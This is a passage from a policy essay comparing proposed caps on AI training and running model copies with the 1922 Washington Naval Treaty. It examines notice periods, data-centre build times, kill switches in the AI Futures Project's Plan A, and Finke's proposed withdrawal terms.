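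Countries do not automatically build more of what a treaty leaves uncapped. In the 1920s, for example, Congress mostly declined to pay for cruisers. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to make copies faster and models better, so they would do most of this in place of adding copies without any order from a government. They could also change a copy's speed with a software setting instead of a three-year building programme.

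The purpose of the cap also affects how much it matters if a country runs fewer but faster copies. If governments fear a rival's total capacity for research or cyberattack, a million copies are as bad as two million running at half the speed. If they mainly fear agents that copy and alter themselves, fewer copies could still be safer, even if they do the same total work.

### How quickly could a power leave?

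Data centres are much faster to build than battleships were. Finke cites a planned minimum of 12 months for a site that uses a gigawatt of power, and about 4 months for the fastest large site yet completed.

| What a departing power would need to do | Time needed | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Build a battleship | 32 to 49 months | 24 months under the Washington treaty |
| Build a large AI data centre | 4 to 12 months | 4 months in Finke's proposal |
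| Start copies on chips it already has | Seconds or minutes | 4 months, if the same rule applied |

The last row is the most dangerous, even though the notice period is much longer than the time needed to start extra copies. A navy that broke its promise to give notice still had to spend years building ships, and its rivals could watch. A power with idle chips could have extra copies running the day it decided to break the cap, so the notice period would protect its rivals only if it chose to honour it.

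Suppose the cap is 1 million copies, and a power has enough chips for 4 million. If it starts the other 3 million and its rival takes a week to notice, the extra copies will have done as much work as one copy could do in more than 57,000 years. Once the rival noticed, it could start extra copies just as fast if it had idle chips too. So the advantage from cheating would be brief, but a week might be enough for a large cyberattack.

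The naval treaty dealt with this problem by requiring ships to be scrapped, since nobody could bring a destroyed battleship back into service after a quarrel. A treaty on copies could require each side to destroy surplus chips or move them out of its reach. Leaving would then take at least as long as building a data centre and finding the chips to fill it. Giving up the chips would be expensive and would also take them away from any civilian work the treaty allowed.

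Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes a more drastic version. The project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as central to the plan. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that each country might hold "kill switches" for the other's new data centres, or that the centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

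A kill switch would make leaving the deal much less tempting than leaving the naval treaty was for Japan, which kept every ship it had built under the treaty. But a rival could also use the switch in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI. If each side fell back to the chips it had owned before the deal, the United States would recover its old lead, and China might see that as a threat only the United States could make.

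### Finke's terms and the naval precedent

Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI training run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

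The naval treaty's notice period protected the powers that stayed, whereas Finke worries about a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. That country could finish a data centre in about four months, so the signatories must be free of the limits within that time if they want to stay ahead. Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements.

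Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has a weakness, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing. Britain prepared during 1936 and laid down two battleships on the first day it was legal. Under a cap on copies, a power could buy chips throughout the five years and switch them on at the end.

Gan's model suggests that five years could also be too long. In the example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the 18.9 months to 31.8, still only about half of Finke's five-year term. The exact figures rest on assumed values, but the problem comes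 from the growth in computing power, which a cap on chips would stop and a cap on copies alone would not.

Finke would include a right to withdraw only because an outsider might catch up. Without that risk, Finke would leave it out, partly because of "the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty" and partly because states have used withdrawal clauses in controversial ways. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still reject North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

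The naval treaty does not support this conclusion, because it had an exit clause and Japan used it. The clause, Article XXIII, did not require a country to give a reason for leaving (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922). Finke's own appendix describes the clause correctly but wrongly dates Japan's notice to "the end of the 24-year period". The treaty had no such period, and Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing. TIME reported at the time that the treaty would end on 31 December 1936.

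The naval case offers some support for a long minimum term. No power could lawfully end the treaty during its first thirteen years in force, and none built a forbidden battleship in that time. This is weak evidence, though, because Japan's government wanted to stay in the treaty for much of that period.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all the parties consent. But a government that badly wants to leave can stop complying. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty before it expired, without using the treaty's withdrawal clause. Without a lawful way out in 1934, Japan might have stayed longer, or it might have started the *Yamato* in secret while the limits still bound everyone else. Because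 Japan could leave openly, the other navies got two years' warning.
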